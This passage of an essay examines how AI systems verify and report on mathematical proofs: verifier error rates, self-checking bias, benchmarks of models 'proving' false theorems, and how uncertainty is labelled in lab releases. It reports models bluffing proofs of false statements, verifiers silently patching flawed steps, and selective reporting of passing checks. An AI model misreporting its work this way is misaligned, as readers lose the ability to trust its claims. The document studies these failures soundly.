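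*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* compares six models as verifiers of olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The verifier in the opening example would score 82.5%, near the middle of that range. So would a stricter one that passed 70% of valid proofs and 5% of flawed ones. A pass from the stricter verifier would raise confidence from 60% to 95%, compared with 83% for the lenient one, but a rejection would be weaker evidence of a flaw, since it would also reject 30% of valid proofs. Readers therefore need both pass rates, rather than the score alone, to judge what a pass is worth.

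The small models trailed the frontier models mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs (the paper calls these errors false negatives, but most other studies call them false positives). Sometimes the verifier repeated the flawed reasoning and endorsed it. In other cases it filled in a missing argument and passed the proof as if the argument had been there. One of the team's prompts makes use of this second behavior by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject the original if it needed repair.

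No single prompt found every error, and the strictest one correctly identified 108 of 140. The team then combined twelve calls, using eight different prompts, and accepted a proof if at least eight calls passed it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. But combining checks doesn't always help. When Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the scores of different judges to select the best of several proofs, they generally did no better than with the best single judge.

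The wording of a prompt can greatly change how strongly a model's acceptance of a proof indicates that the proof is valid. Mahdavi and colleagues had one Qwen model check the same proofs under different prompts and took the majority of five verdicts. Under a general prompt, 18% of the proofs it accepted were valid, compared with 58% under a strict prompt. The odds that an accepted proof was valid rose from about 0.22 to 1.36, so acceptance under the strict prompt was about six times as strong as evidence. However, the model then accepted 87% of the valid proofs instead of nearly all of them. In the six-model comparison, a version of the same strict prompt made verifiers reject so many correct proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%.

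Frontier models were also more likely to give the same verdict three times in a row. This makes their judgments easier to reproduce, but it also means that repeating the check adds less evidence, and adds none if the verifier always gives the same verdict.

Even measured accuracy can overstate how well a verifier checks proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a trivial rule for one widely used set of graded proofs: call a proof incorrect if the problem mentions a triangle; otherwise, call it correct only if the text contains a row of three hyphens. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because the models that wrote the proofs had often failed at geometry, and those that wrote the most correct proofs happened to separate sections with hyphens.

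A verifier can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) includes a test that compares a verifier's verdict and explanation with expert annotations. The models sometimes classified a proof correctly but gave an incorrect or incomplete account of what was wrong with it. They were again weakest at rejecting invalid proofs.

### When the checker resembles the author

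These rates are averages over proofs by various authors. A model checking its own proof may do worse, because whatever led it to make a mistake can also lead it to accept the mistake.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compares how 37 open models check their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. Its measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. In the opening example, verifier gain would be 0.83 − 0.60 = 0.23.

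Gains were smallest when a model checked its own solutions and largest when a model from a different family checked them. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. A model accepted another model's mistakes more often when the two models' solutions were more similar.

Part of the explanation may be that strong models already check their work as they solve a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. If the 60% prior comes from solutions that the model has already checked, another check of the same kind adds little. Their problems, which included Sudoku puzzles and factual questions, had answers that a program could mark, so the size of the effect on proofs is unknown.

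Self-checks can help on some questions. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had small models answer multiple-choice questions and then judge whether their answers were correct. Phalod compared these judgments with a confidence score taken from the probabilities of the answer options. On difficult science questions, the self-check raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886. On questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, the same model's AUROC rose only from 0.593 to 0.667. The smallest model's fell from 0.562 to 0.363, which means it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. These results fit the idea that self-checks catch slips better than false beliefs, although Phalod cautions that the two sets of questions don't cleanly separate those kinds of error.

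Using many models doesn't guarantee independence either. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, reports that nine frontier models acting as judges are worth only about two independent votes. At the rates in the opening example, nine independent passes would leave almost no chance of a flaw, while two would leave a 6% chance.

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that attempts open problems in research mathematics and checks its own proofs. In an early version, one model wrote and checked the proofs in separate calls, so it couldn't see its earlier working when it checked them. It still missed subtle flaws because it had the same habits of reasoning in both calls.

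The later version of QED divides the check into stages. The verifier first compares the proved statement with the original problem word by word, because models sometimes prove an easier theorem. It then looks up every cited result and examines how the parts of the argument fit together. It reads a proof line by line only if the proof passes these earlier checks. When GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and experts later accepted all 17.

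None of the accepted proofs was flawed. An and colleagues describe this as a false positive rate of zero, but it measures how confident we can be in a proof that passes. With 17 independent proofs, the true share of accepted proofs that are flawed could still be as high as 16%. To estimate the false acceptance rate, the share of flawed proofs that pass, we would need to know how many of the 197 rejected candidates were flawed. If most were, the rate was very low. A check can therefore still be useful when the same model wrote the proof, provided that the check covers the right questions.

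### Writing out the details

A verifier can call a proof correct without working through it, perhaps only because the theorem is familiar and the tone is confident. Sun's step-by-step system makes this harder by requiring the verifier to record, for each step, what the proof has already established, which outside results the step uses, and how the conclusion follows from these by routine logic and algebra.

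In the student's limit argument, the verifier would have to state the dominated convergence theorem in full, including the need for a bounding function g, which the proof doesn't supply. Having to write out this condition would keep the verifier from missing it, as a reader who sees only the theorem's name could.

The instructions also forbid the verifier to replace the author's inference with a different argument, which guards against fixing a flawed step without reporting it. Sun found that the whole-proof check had missed proofs that presented unfamiliar, incorrect mathematics in an orderly form. Tracing each outside result to a source exposed those errors.

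Sun's evidence for the method is thin. A simpler version, which read the proofs sentence by sentence without keeping these records, classified 18 of the 21 test proofs correctly on average, the same total as the full system. The full system accepted none of the ten flawed proofs, but with such a small sample, the true rate at which it accepts flawed proofs could be as high as 26%. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 correctly when Sun just asked it to find flaws or gaps, though Sun suspects it had learned from published discussions of these proofs.

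Unjustified premises seem to be a common fault in model-written proofs of research-level mathematics. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) reports a manual audit of eight such proofs, each of which depended on at least one unjustified premise. In one proof, the model presented a false claim about two probability measures as a fundamental result of the field, without a citation, and reasoned correctly from there. An automated tool for finding such premises missed one of the eight proofs, in which the premise wasn't introduced by a phrase such as "it is a standard result".

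### Typed steps

In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) designed a format that makes hidden premises easier to see. A model rewrites a solution as a series of states, each listing what the solution has established and what it still has to find. Every step from one state to the next has one of three labels: citation, computation or given in the problem. For each step, a judge then checks whether the stated justification accounts for every change between the two states.

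Suppose one state contains x² = 3x and the next contains x = 3, with the label "computation". Dividing by x is valid only if x isn't zero, so the judge should reject the step unless an earlier state contains x ≠ 0. A reader could easily miss this gap in ordinary prose. Other judges check that each citation exists and applies, and that the first state contains nothing beyond the problem.

Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria's format on 95 machine-generated arguments from 15 subjects. Each argument had one planted error, and GPT-5.5 judged it both in that format and as a whole.

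| Planted error | Caught step by step in Theoria | Caught by judging the whole argument |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 29 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

The false acceptance rate was 5% for Theoria and 17% for the whole-argument judge. Almost all of the difference came from hidden premises, as the designers had predicted. The 17% is also an average over a wide range, since the judge missed 38% of the hidden premises but only 5% of the arithmetic errors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) raises a similar concern about averages and requires a limit on the chance of accepting each false claim.

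Planted errors may be easier to find than the ones models make on their own. On 185 expert-level questions, most of them probably mathematical, Theoria certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key. Two models rated whole answers instead, and of the 105 answers each rated highest, 97 and 98 were correct, so Theoria's elaborate format gave no gain in precision. But the methods made different mistakes. At least one of the three erred on 15 questions, and all three erred on only two of those. This is some evidence that a second check of a different kind is more useful than repeating the first.

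Theoria's format can't reveal a misreading that runs through the whole solution. If a solver reads "at most" as "at least" and the judge of the first state misses it, every later step may still be valid.

### Is the statement true?

The useful check that takes the least work is testing a claim on examples before trying to prove it. If the assistant had tried a few sequences of functions, it might have found the tent functions that disprove the student's claim. Models often skip this check when a user asks for a proof.

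In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) changed problems from 2025 competitions into plausible but false statements and asked models to prove them. For example, one problem was to find all functions satisfying a certain equation. The altered version was to prove that a nonzero solution exists, which is false. GPT-5 did best of the eleven models but still produced "proofs" of 28.5% of the 501 false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 70.1%.

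This happened more often on harder problems. On problems that called for a proof, GPT-5 "proved" 20.8% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it couldn't. Readers are most likely to need help with the problems it can't solve.

The models were responding partly to the request itself. When Petrov and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to prove the opposite of each false statement, it tried 97.7% of the time. Telling models to check the problem before solving it reduced false proofs, by 34.4 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1. For the small Qwen model, repeated self-checking lowered the rate from 55.5% to 43.1%, and warning both the solver and the checker against going along with a false statement lowered it to 32.1%. Choosing among 16 responses by the model's stated confidence hardly helped.

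Models failed in similar ways on university-level problems. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), which is unrelated to the QED system, an expert comments that an OpenAI model's algebra proof contained all the work needed to show that the statement was false, but the model failed to detect this and declared the statement proved.

The best recent model has done much better. In BrokenArXiv, part of the test suite that Dekoninck and colleagues maintain, models try to prove false claims taken from recent research. Since August 2026, the claims have been real conjectures and predictions that new papers refuted, which are harder to recognize as false than altered theorems. GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement in the August edition, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, sometimes did. However, the prompt is to *try* to prove the claim, which may leave more room for doubt than a simple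 request for a proof.

If a model rarely claims to prove false statements, its claim to have a proof is good evidence that the theorem is true. It is weaker evidence that the proof is valid, because BrokenArXiv doesn't test for flawed proofs of true statements.

### What "I checked this" may fairly mean

An assistant that rereads a proof in the conversation where it wrote it can fairly say that it "reread" the proof. An and colleagues found that a model tends to accept its own argument in this situation because its earlier reasoning is still in its context. "Checked" is more reasonable if a fresh session saw only the problem and the proof, and more reasonable still if a model from another family read the proof. The assistant should say which of these happened, because readers otherwise tend to assume that the checker was independent.

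The assistant's report should also say what the checker looked for. A checker can confirm that every cited result exists without confirming that its conditions hold. A line-by-line reading may miss that the proof answers a different question from the one asked. Neither is a formal check by a proof assistant, which the word "verified" could easily suggest.

Repeated checks can mislead readers if the assistant leaves out the failures. Suppose the assistant runs up to five independent checks of a proof with the verifier from the opening example, stopping at the first pass. A flawed proof has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of passing at least once, and a valid one is almost certain to. A reader who learns only that the proof passed should therefore raise their confidence from 60% to just 64%. If the assistant had run all five checks and reported four passes and one rejection, the reader could have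 reached about 92%.

Revision causes a similar problem. When an assistant rewrites a proof until a verifier accepts it, any remaining errors are likely to be ones this verifier misses, so the final pass is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt. A different checker should read the final version. If none has, the assistant could fairly say: "I revised this proof twice after a separate session of the same model found errors. That session found none on its last reading, and nobody else has checked the proof."

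## What an honest report on unchecked mathematics contains

A record of checks shows who has looked at a proof and how. Readers also need to know where the argument is weakest and what they can still use if that part fails. Some ways of reporting this save readers far more work than others.

### Three reports on one argument

Take the student who asked whether a limit of functions with integral 1 must also have integral 1. Suppose the assistant has written its argument from dominated convergence, has not checked it, and doesn't know about the tents that refute it. It could report its work like this:

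> Yes, the integral of f is 1. Each fₙ has integral 1, and by dominated convergence the integral of the limit is the limit of the integrals. This completes the proof.

The student has no reason to look harder at one step than at another, and may well hand the proof in. A more timid assistant might write:

> I believe the integral of f is probably 1, but I could be wrong. Each fₙ should be integrable because it is continuous. It seems we can then exchange the limit and the integral, which would suggest the answer is 1. I suggest verifying this independently.

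This is less misleading, but the student still doesn't know what to verify. The answer hedges the integrability of a continuous function, which is certain, as heavily as the exchange, which fails. If the assistant hedges everything equally, its right and wrong proofs carry the same warning, so the warning predicts errors no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

A specific report is longer, but every sentence in it gives the student something to use:

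> My argument that the integral of f is 1 has a gap. It exchanges a limit and an integral using the dominated convergence theorem, which needs one function g with a finite integral such that |fₙ(x)| ≤ g(x) for every n and x. I have not found such a g, and your assumptions do not imply that one exists. If all your functions stay within some fixed bound, that bound serves as g and the proof is complete. The other steps are routine. Nobody has checked this argument, and I have not looked for a counterexample. I would start with functions that have tall, narrow peaks.

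A student whose functions never exceed 10 in absolute value has nothing more to do. Any other student can try functions with tall peaks, and will probably find the tents within minutes, or can ask a teacher one precise question. The assistant knew no more about the answer in this version than in the others, and it would have done better still to try functions with tall peaks itself.

An assistant can write the specific report only if it notices the missing condition. If it has forgotten the condition, it will write the first report in good faith, so telling it to flag doubtful steps wouldn't help. A stricter instruction would be to list the conditions of every theorem it uses and say where the argument meets each one, even when it has no doubts. The assistant would then have to write something next to "g", and a reader could see if it was nonsense.

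### Forms of report

The specific report combines a verdict, a mark on one step and a conditional result. These are three of the main forms available:

| Form | Example for the student's question | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict at the top | "I do not have a complete proof." | Decide whether to read on |
| Mark on a step | "Step 2 needs a function g that I have not found." | Check that step first |
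| Conditional theorem | "If a suitable g exists, the integral of f is 1." | Use the result wherever the condition holds |
| Partial result | "If no fₙ is ever negative, the integral of f is at most 1." | Rely on the weaker result |
| Probability | "I give the claim a 60% chance of being true." | Compare it with other claims |
| Abstention | "I could not settle this." | Look elsewhere, having lost little time |

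An assistant can replace a doubtful claim with a conditional theorem that it can prove. Number theorists have long written theorems that begin "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", a conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. When someone proves the condition, or a weaker one that suffices, every such theorem automatically becomes unconditional. Leech and colleagues expect this to follow from one result in OpenAI's October 2026 release, which excluded zeros from part of the region where they might have been.

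A conditional theorem can be valid but useless. For example, "If limits and integrals can always be exchanged, the integral of f is 1" gives no information about the integral, because the condition is false. An assistant that offers a conditional theorem should therefore say what evidence it has for the condition and whether the condition is any easier to establish than the original claim.

The partial result in the table is a case of Fatou's lemma, a standard theorem about non-negative functions. It is also the best possible. For any constant c between 0 and 1, the functions c + (1 − c) × tent have integral 1 (from the second tent on), but their limit has integral c. So the student loses the original theorem but keeps a true and fairly sharp one, which an assistant that abstained would not have mentioned.

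### Numbers or status labels

The main argument for stating uncertainty in numbers is that people interpret the same words differently. *Effective Communication of Uncertainty in the IPCC Reports* (Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012) tested how readers interpret phrases such as "very likely", which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines numerically in its reports. Readers took the phrases to be less extreme than the panel intended, and their interpretations varied widely. Printing the numbers beside the words brought those interpretations closer to the panel's definitions.

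Confidence figures also help readers decide which proofs to check first. If ten proofs all carry the label "reread once by the same model", a mathematician can't use the label to choose among them, but could use figures that tend to be higher for correct proofs than for incorrect ones.

A reader can check a status label such as "a separate session of the same model read the final version" against a log of the session, but can't tell from one proof whether a stated confidence of 90% was honest. Labels also don't depend on the model's judgment of itself, which was very poor in the forecasts that Khaitan and colleagues collected.

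How an assistant words its doubt can change what readers do. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained first-person doubt, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

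In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's own confidence.

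Neither study used proofs. If the effect of length carries over to proofs, it is a serious problem, because they are long explanations by nature and an assistant can always add pages. It is also a reason to put the verdict and the weakest step before the argument.

On balance, an assistant should always give the status of an argument and add a number when a record supports it. "I am 90% confident" is a weak statement by itself. "Experts have graded 200 proofs of this kind to which I gave 90%, and 141 were valid" is much better, because the reader can then use about 70% instead.

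### Jaffe and Quinn's proposal

Mathematicians argued about how to label unproved work long before AI could produce any. In *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn worried about speculative results entering mathematics from physics. They used "theoretical" for mathematics that rests on intuition and incomplete argument, and "rigorous" for mathematics with proofs. They valued both, but thought that confusing them did damage, because later researchers can't tell which results they can build on, and because nobody has much reason to write a proof if the first person to announce the theorem takes all the credit.

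They mostly proposed changing the vocabulary of speculative work, using "conjecture" in place of "theorem", "predict" for "show", and "supporting argument" for "proof". They also wanted the title or abstract to warn the reader, and a large share of the credit to go to whoever supplies the rigorous proof.

One of their cautionary examples was William Thurston's geometrization theorem for a large class of three-dimensional spaces. They complained that Thurston had never published the full proof and that the claim had become an obstacle to others. Thurston replied in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that they had started from the wrong question, because mathematicians' real task is to advance human understanding and proofs are one means of doing so. Early in his career he had proved many theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, and published them in the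 usual style. Other mathematicians soon left the field, partly because the papers were so hard to follow. With geometrization he put his effort into explaining the ideas and building up shared background, and the subject flourished.

Thurston's reply works less well as a defense of unlabeled AI proofs. His colleagues questioned him for years, and he could draw on his own understanding of the argument when he answered. An assistant can also answer questions, but if it missed an error while writing a proof, it may miss it again when a reader asks about that step. Readers of AI proofs therefore need Jaffe and Quinn's labels more than Thurston's colleagues did.

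He was right, however, that a label can't make a reader understand a proof. A reader may know that a proof is formally verified and still not know why the theorem holds. The concern about credit has also returned. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends treating the work of turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics as an important contribution in itself.

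### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Under the spec, the assistant should mention its uncertainty whenever this would or should affect what the user does, especially when the stakes are high. It should use everyday language and avoid percentages, such as the probability that a proof is correct, unless the user or developer asks for them.

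One of OpenAI's examples is a hard problem from the AIME, whose questions have numerical answers. OpenAI treats both a confident wrong solution and the reply "This question is too hard for me" as violations. It finds only "minor issues" when the assistant tries several approaches and admits that it failed, or when it gives a wrong answer but names an assumption it isn't sure of.

That last response resembles the specific report to the student. It ranks below a correct solution, which is appropriate when a correct solution can be found. On an open problem, however, a flawed argument with its doubtful assumption marked may be the best anyone has.

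The ranking is hard to apply to proofs because it has only right and wrong answers, and a proof can reach a true conclusion through a false step. The earlier argument that 30 divides n⁵ − n did this, so presenting it confidently would be both the best outcome and the worst. The ranking also doesn't show how much better or worse one outcome is than another. If a hedged wrong answer does as much harm as a hedged right answer does good, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%.

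OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That clarification applies directly to requests to prove false theorems. The update also removed guidance meant for older models that did not reason before answering.

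Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, relies more on judgment than on rules. In it, Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to be calibrated about its own confidence, but they reject "hedge-everything" help. They compare justified reliance on an AI to reliance on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, and they argue that such trust is healthy only if people would trust the source less when it became less reliable. The timid report to the student fails this test because it would read the same however reliable the assistant was.

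Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that clear rules make violations easier to identify, which is a good reason to have a fixed rule for reporting checks, even in a document that mostly avoids rules. Whether a second session read a proof is a matter of fact, so a false report of it is easier to identify than a misjudged tone about a doubtful lemma.

### Asking for honesty in the prompt

Users can ask for a more exact report than a model gives by default. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used a prompt with a rule headed "Honesty About Completeness". Under this rule, a model that can't find a complete solution must not write one that only looks correct, and should instead present the significant partial results it can prove, such as a key lemma, one case of several, or an upper bound without a proof that it is attainable.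 The prompt also requires the response to open with a verdict on whether the solution is complete or partial.

A second prompt has the model act as a verifier and classify every fault as either a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error breaks the logic of the proof, and the verifier stops checking whatever depends on it. When the verifier finds a justification gap, it assumes the step's conclusion is true and continues. In effect, this turns a proof with gaps into a conditional theorem, which holds if the assumed conclusions are true.

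*Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin et al., 2026) reused both prompts in a system that finds an answer in ordinary language before proving it in Lean. The sample report in the verifier's prompt happens to include an exchange of a limit and an integral without justification, and classifies it as a justification gap. That label is right if the functions are bounded by 10, but it is too mild for the student's original claim, because the conclusion is false and the verifier would check the remaining steps as if it were true. The verifier could tell the two cases apart by trying to fill the gap, but the prompt forbids this.

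With the full procedure, Huang and Yang solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models. Those models had scored 21% to 38% when the best of 32 attempts was chosen. The honesty rule probably contributed little to the improvement, because when Huang and Yang sampled the first drafts, which the models had written under that rule, they found the overall quality "pretty low". The improvement came from later rounds of review and revision, and the system accepted a solution only after it had passed the verifier five times.

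The rule also gives a model no way to report moderate doubt. The verdict must be "complete" or "partial", and the detailed solution may contain only rigorous proof, without commentary. A model that is 85% sure of step 7 has to claim a complete solution or withdraw the step, and either way the reader doesn't learn that step 7 is the one to check.

*ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a project on research-level problems, includes a prompt with the opposite aim. It tells the model to commit to a full attempt and says that a confident wrong attempt is worth more than a hedge. The model may never conclude that a problem is open, but it must end the attempt with a line listing what it proved and what it assumed without proof. For the student, an honest last line would read "Assumed without proof: that the limit and the integral can be exchanged", which is more useful than the entire timid report. But that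 line would follow a page of argument that presented the claim as settled, and the student might not read that far.

Many prompts do not mention failure. *First Proof* (2026) tested its first set of problems on two commercial models before publishing them in February 2026. Both prompts it used said that the question had an answer and asked for the model's best effort at a rigorous and complete one, but neither said what to do if the model couldn't find a proof. A model that bluffs in reply is still at fault, but the prompts didn't make it easy to report that it had proved only a lemma.

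### Declining to answer

At the 2025 olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model solved five problems and gave no answer to the sixth. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), the researcher Alex Wei calls the model's awareness of what it doesn't know an early sign of progress. A single abstention is weak evidence of a general ability, but it contrasts sharply with the olympiad proofs of early 2025, which nearly always came with a claim of success.

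Aletheia is a Google DeepMind system for research mathematics. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of it on the ten FirstProof problems, with no human help in producing the solutions. Both versions failed to return a solution on the same four problems. In some of these cases the system wrote "No solution found", and in others it ran out of time. A timeout spares the reader a bad proof but isn't really a report. Experts judged the solutions to the other six problems.

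| Result on the ten problems | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| No solution returned | 4 | 4 |
| Judged correct | 4 | 5 |
| Flawed, inadequate or answering a different question | 2 | 1 |

The headline result was six problems solved, but this counts the better of the two solutions to each problem, which the team chose using its own expertise. Someone with only one version would have received six solutions, four or five of them correct. These figures don't show whether either version abstained from a problem it could have solved.

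Abstention still saves a lot of work. Suppose an expert needs five hours to check each solution. Checking Aletheia B's six solutions would take 30 hours and yield five correct ones, or six hours per correct solution. If it had also submitted four flawed proofs, the expert would have spent ten hours per correct solution. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept a system that solved fewer problems if its answers were more reliable, because experts have little time for checking.

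Before the experts saw the solutions, another Gemini model read each one and labeled it correct, wrong or fixable. It rejected one attempt at problem 3, which turned a wrong submission into an abstention. "Correct" was supposed to mean flawless. The experts accepted eight of the ten solutions with that label. One of the other two used an outdated meaning of a technical term and so answered a different question. The model revised the two "fixable" solutions, and the experts accepted one.

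The other revised solution, to problem 7, failed in much the same way as the student's proof. It used a rule for multiplying Euler characteristics, which are numbers that describe the shape of a space, without proving the finiteness condition that the rule requires. A list of theorems and their conditions would have pointed a reader to that step. Feng and colleagues also note that problem 7 took about ten times more computation than earlier problems, partly because the solutions needed more rounds to pass Aletheia's own verifier. A pass after many revisions is weaker evidence than a pass on the first try, so the report should include the number of rounds.

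Aletheia B's correct solution to the same problem shows why a report should state even assumptions that seem obvious. The solution assumed, without saying so, that certain symmetry groups, called semisimple Lie groups, can be represented by matrices. Specialists in this area usually assume this, but Sun's step-by-step checker failed to recognize the convention. When given the assumption and a sketch of the official solution, the checker considered two possible flaws and correctly dismissed a false alarm. One sentence stating the convention might have saved a careful outsider the same trouble.

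On problem 8, five of seven experts accepted Aletheia B's solution and two called it incomplete. Feng and colleagues found that the seven agreed about the mathematics. None had found an error, and most thought that parts of two steps were sketchy. They disagreed only about whether such a proof counts as "publishable after minor revisions". Marking the sketchy steps would have given all seven readers the same information, whereas a one-word verdict required them to choose between accepting the proof and calling it incomplete.

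An abstention can also be too wordy. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system that tried 33 problems, most of them submitted by mathematicians at ETH Zurich. Some of its outputs mainly explained why the problem was difficult and made little progress on it. Such an explanation may help a beginner, but the person who submitted the problem probably knew it already. A report of a failed attempt is more useful to an expert if it records which approaches the system tried and where each one failed.

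### Labels on public releases

Unlike Google DeepMind, OpenAI published attempts at all ten First Proof problems. In its statement of February 20, 2026, it said that five of the attempts had "a high chance of being correct" and that several others were under review. It also withdrew its earlier view that the attempt at problem 2 was likely correct.

One failure doesn't show that "likely" was the wrong word. If the other five hold up, five of the six attempts the company favored were right, which is about what most people would expect from "likely". But the labels gave readers little other information. "Likely correct" doesn't identify the step that worried the experts, so a reader of problem 2 had to check everything. The labels also reflected the opinions of people at OpenAI and outside experts, so they are weak evidence of whether the model itself could have given them.

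For the second round of First Proof, in June 2026, the organizers ran the models themselves and had 30 mathematicians grade the answers. The best entry, from ETH Zurich, solved six of ten problems. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that several solutions to one problem adapted an earlier paper without citing it, in places copying its phrases line by line. The missing citation matters for checking as well as for credit, because a reader who knows the source can compare the two arguments and concentrate on what changed.

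The largest test of labels came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI labeled 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. As of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, though this is easy to check for some. For example, the statement of the zeta function result is nine lines long and uses the standard library's own definition.

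The first corrections came within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others had borrowed from it. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more manuscripts that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. Three withdrawals in 722 is 0.4%, but few people can have read most of the manuscripts closely in four days, so this is only a lower limit on the share with serious errors.

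The three withdrawals had a single cause, and other manuscripts in the release are connected in similar ways. The 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release. If those two results and the paper's own argument each had an independent 95% chance of being valid, the whole proof would have about an 86% chance. A label at the top naming the two results would make it explicit that the theorem is conditional on them, and readers would know to return to the paper if OpenAI withdrew either one.

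### The Advisory Group's recommendations

A week before the October release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent body at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, published rules for such releases. It had first surveyed mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes papers that some mathematician fully understands, which should go through the usual channels, from papers that nobody yet understands. For the second kind, it recommends that a lab:

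- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result;
- formalize the proof where possible, and otherwise state how far formalization has got, for example that it takes certain standard results for granted;
- explain how it chose the problems, and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve;
- cite earlier work, and deposit the papers in a repository that no AI lab controls and that records every change.

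The number of failures affects how far a reader should trust the successes. Suppose a model can solve 340 problems in a set and, for 1% of the rest, produces a flawed proof that passes the lab's checks. If the set has 400 problems, the lab will release about 341 proofs, nearly all of them valid. If it has 4,000, the lab will release about 377, of which about 37 will be flawed. The proofs would look the same to a reader in both cases.

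Willison (2026) raised this point about an earlier OpenAI release of ten results in August. OpenAI had said that each result cost less than $2,000, but not how many problems it had spent the same amount on without success. In October, the company said it had posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 in the release were about 9% of the total, and the fully solved ones were about 6%.

The October release only partly met the other recommendations. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on the group's advice, and it lists Lean proofs, estimates of computing cost and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. The group had asked for prompts and a summary for every result, but Leech and colleagues point out that only ten proofs came with either. They also object to OpenAI's calling the summaries "reasoning traces". A reader who takes a compressed summary for a full record may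 think the model never tried an approach that the summary left out. OpenAI put the manuscripts in its own online repository, though it says it is looking into community-run alternatives.

Some objections are more fundamental than complaints about incomplete labels. The *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* recommendations open by asking labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, so the group's rules cover a practice that it doesn't endorse. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* criticizes announcing results in press releases and blog posts without the information that others need to evaluate them. It also states that human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of published work, whatever tools they used.

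The mathematicians at the Harvard summit took the same view of authors' responsibility, and added that neither formal nor AI checking replaces it. An assistant can't take on that responsibility, but it can tell readers when nobody else has. For most of the 722 manuscripts, readers would have learned more from the sentence "No person has read this proof" than from the word "theorem".

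## Training models to report their uncertainty

A model can be prompted to state its doubts, but its training may have rewarded it for leaving them out. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses, a program or another model scores them, and each update makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics, the score has usually depended only on whether the final answer matches the known one.

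### Why rewarding right answers teaches guessing

If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0, a model with a 5% chance of being right averages 0.05 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under this scoring, abstaining is never the model's best response, whatever it believes about the answer. Adding a warning doesn't change an answer's score either, so training gives the model no reason to include one.

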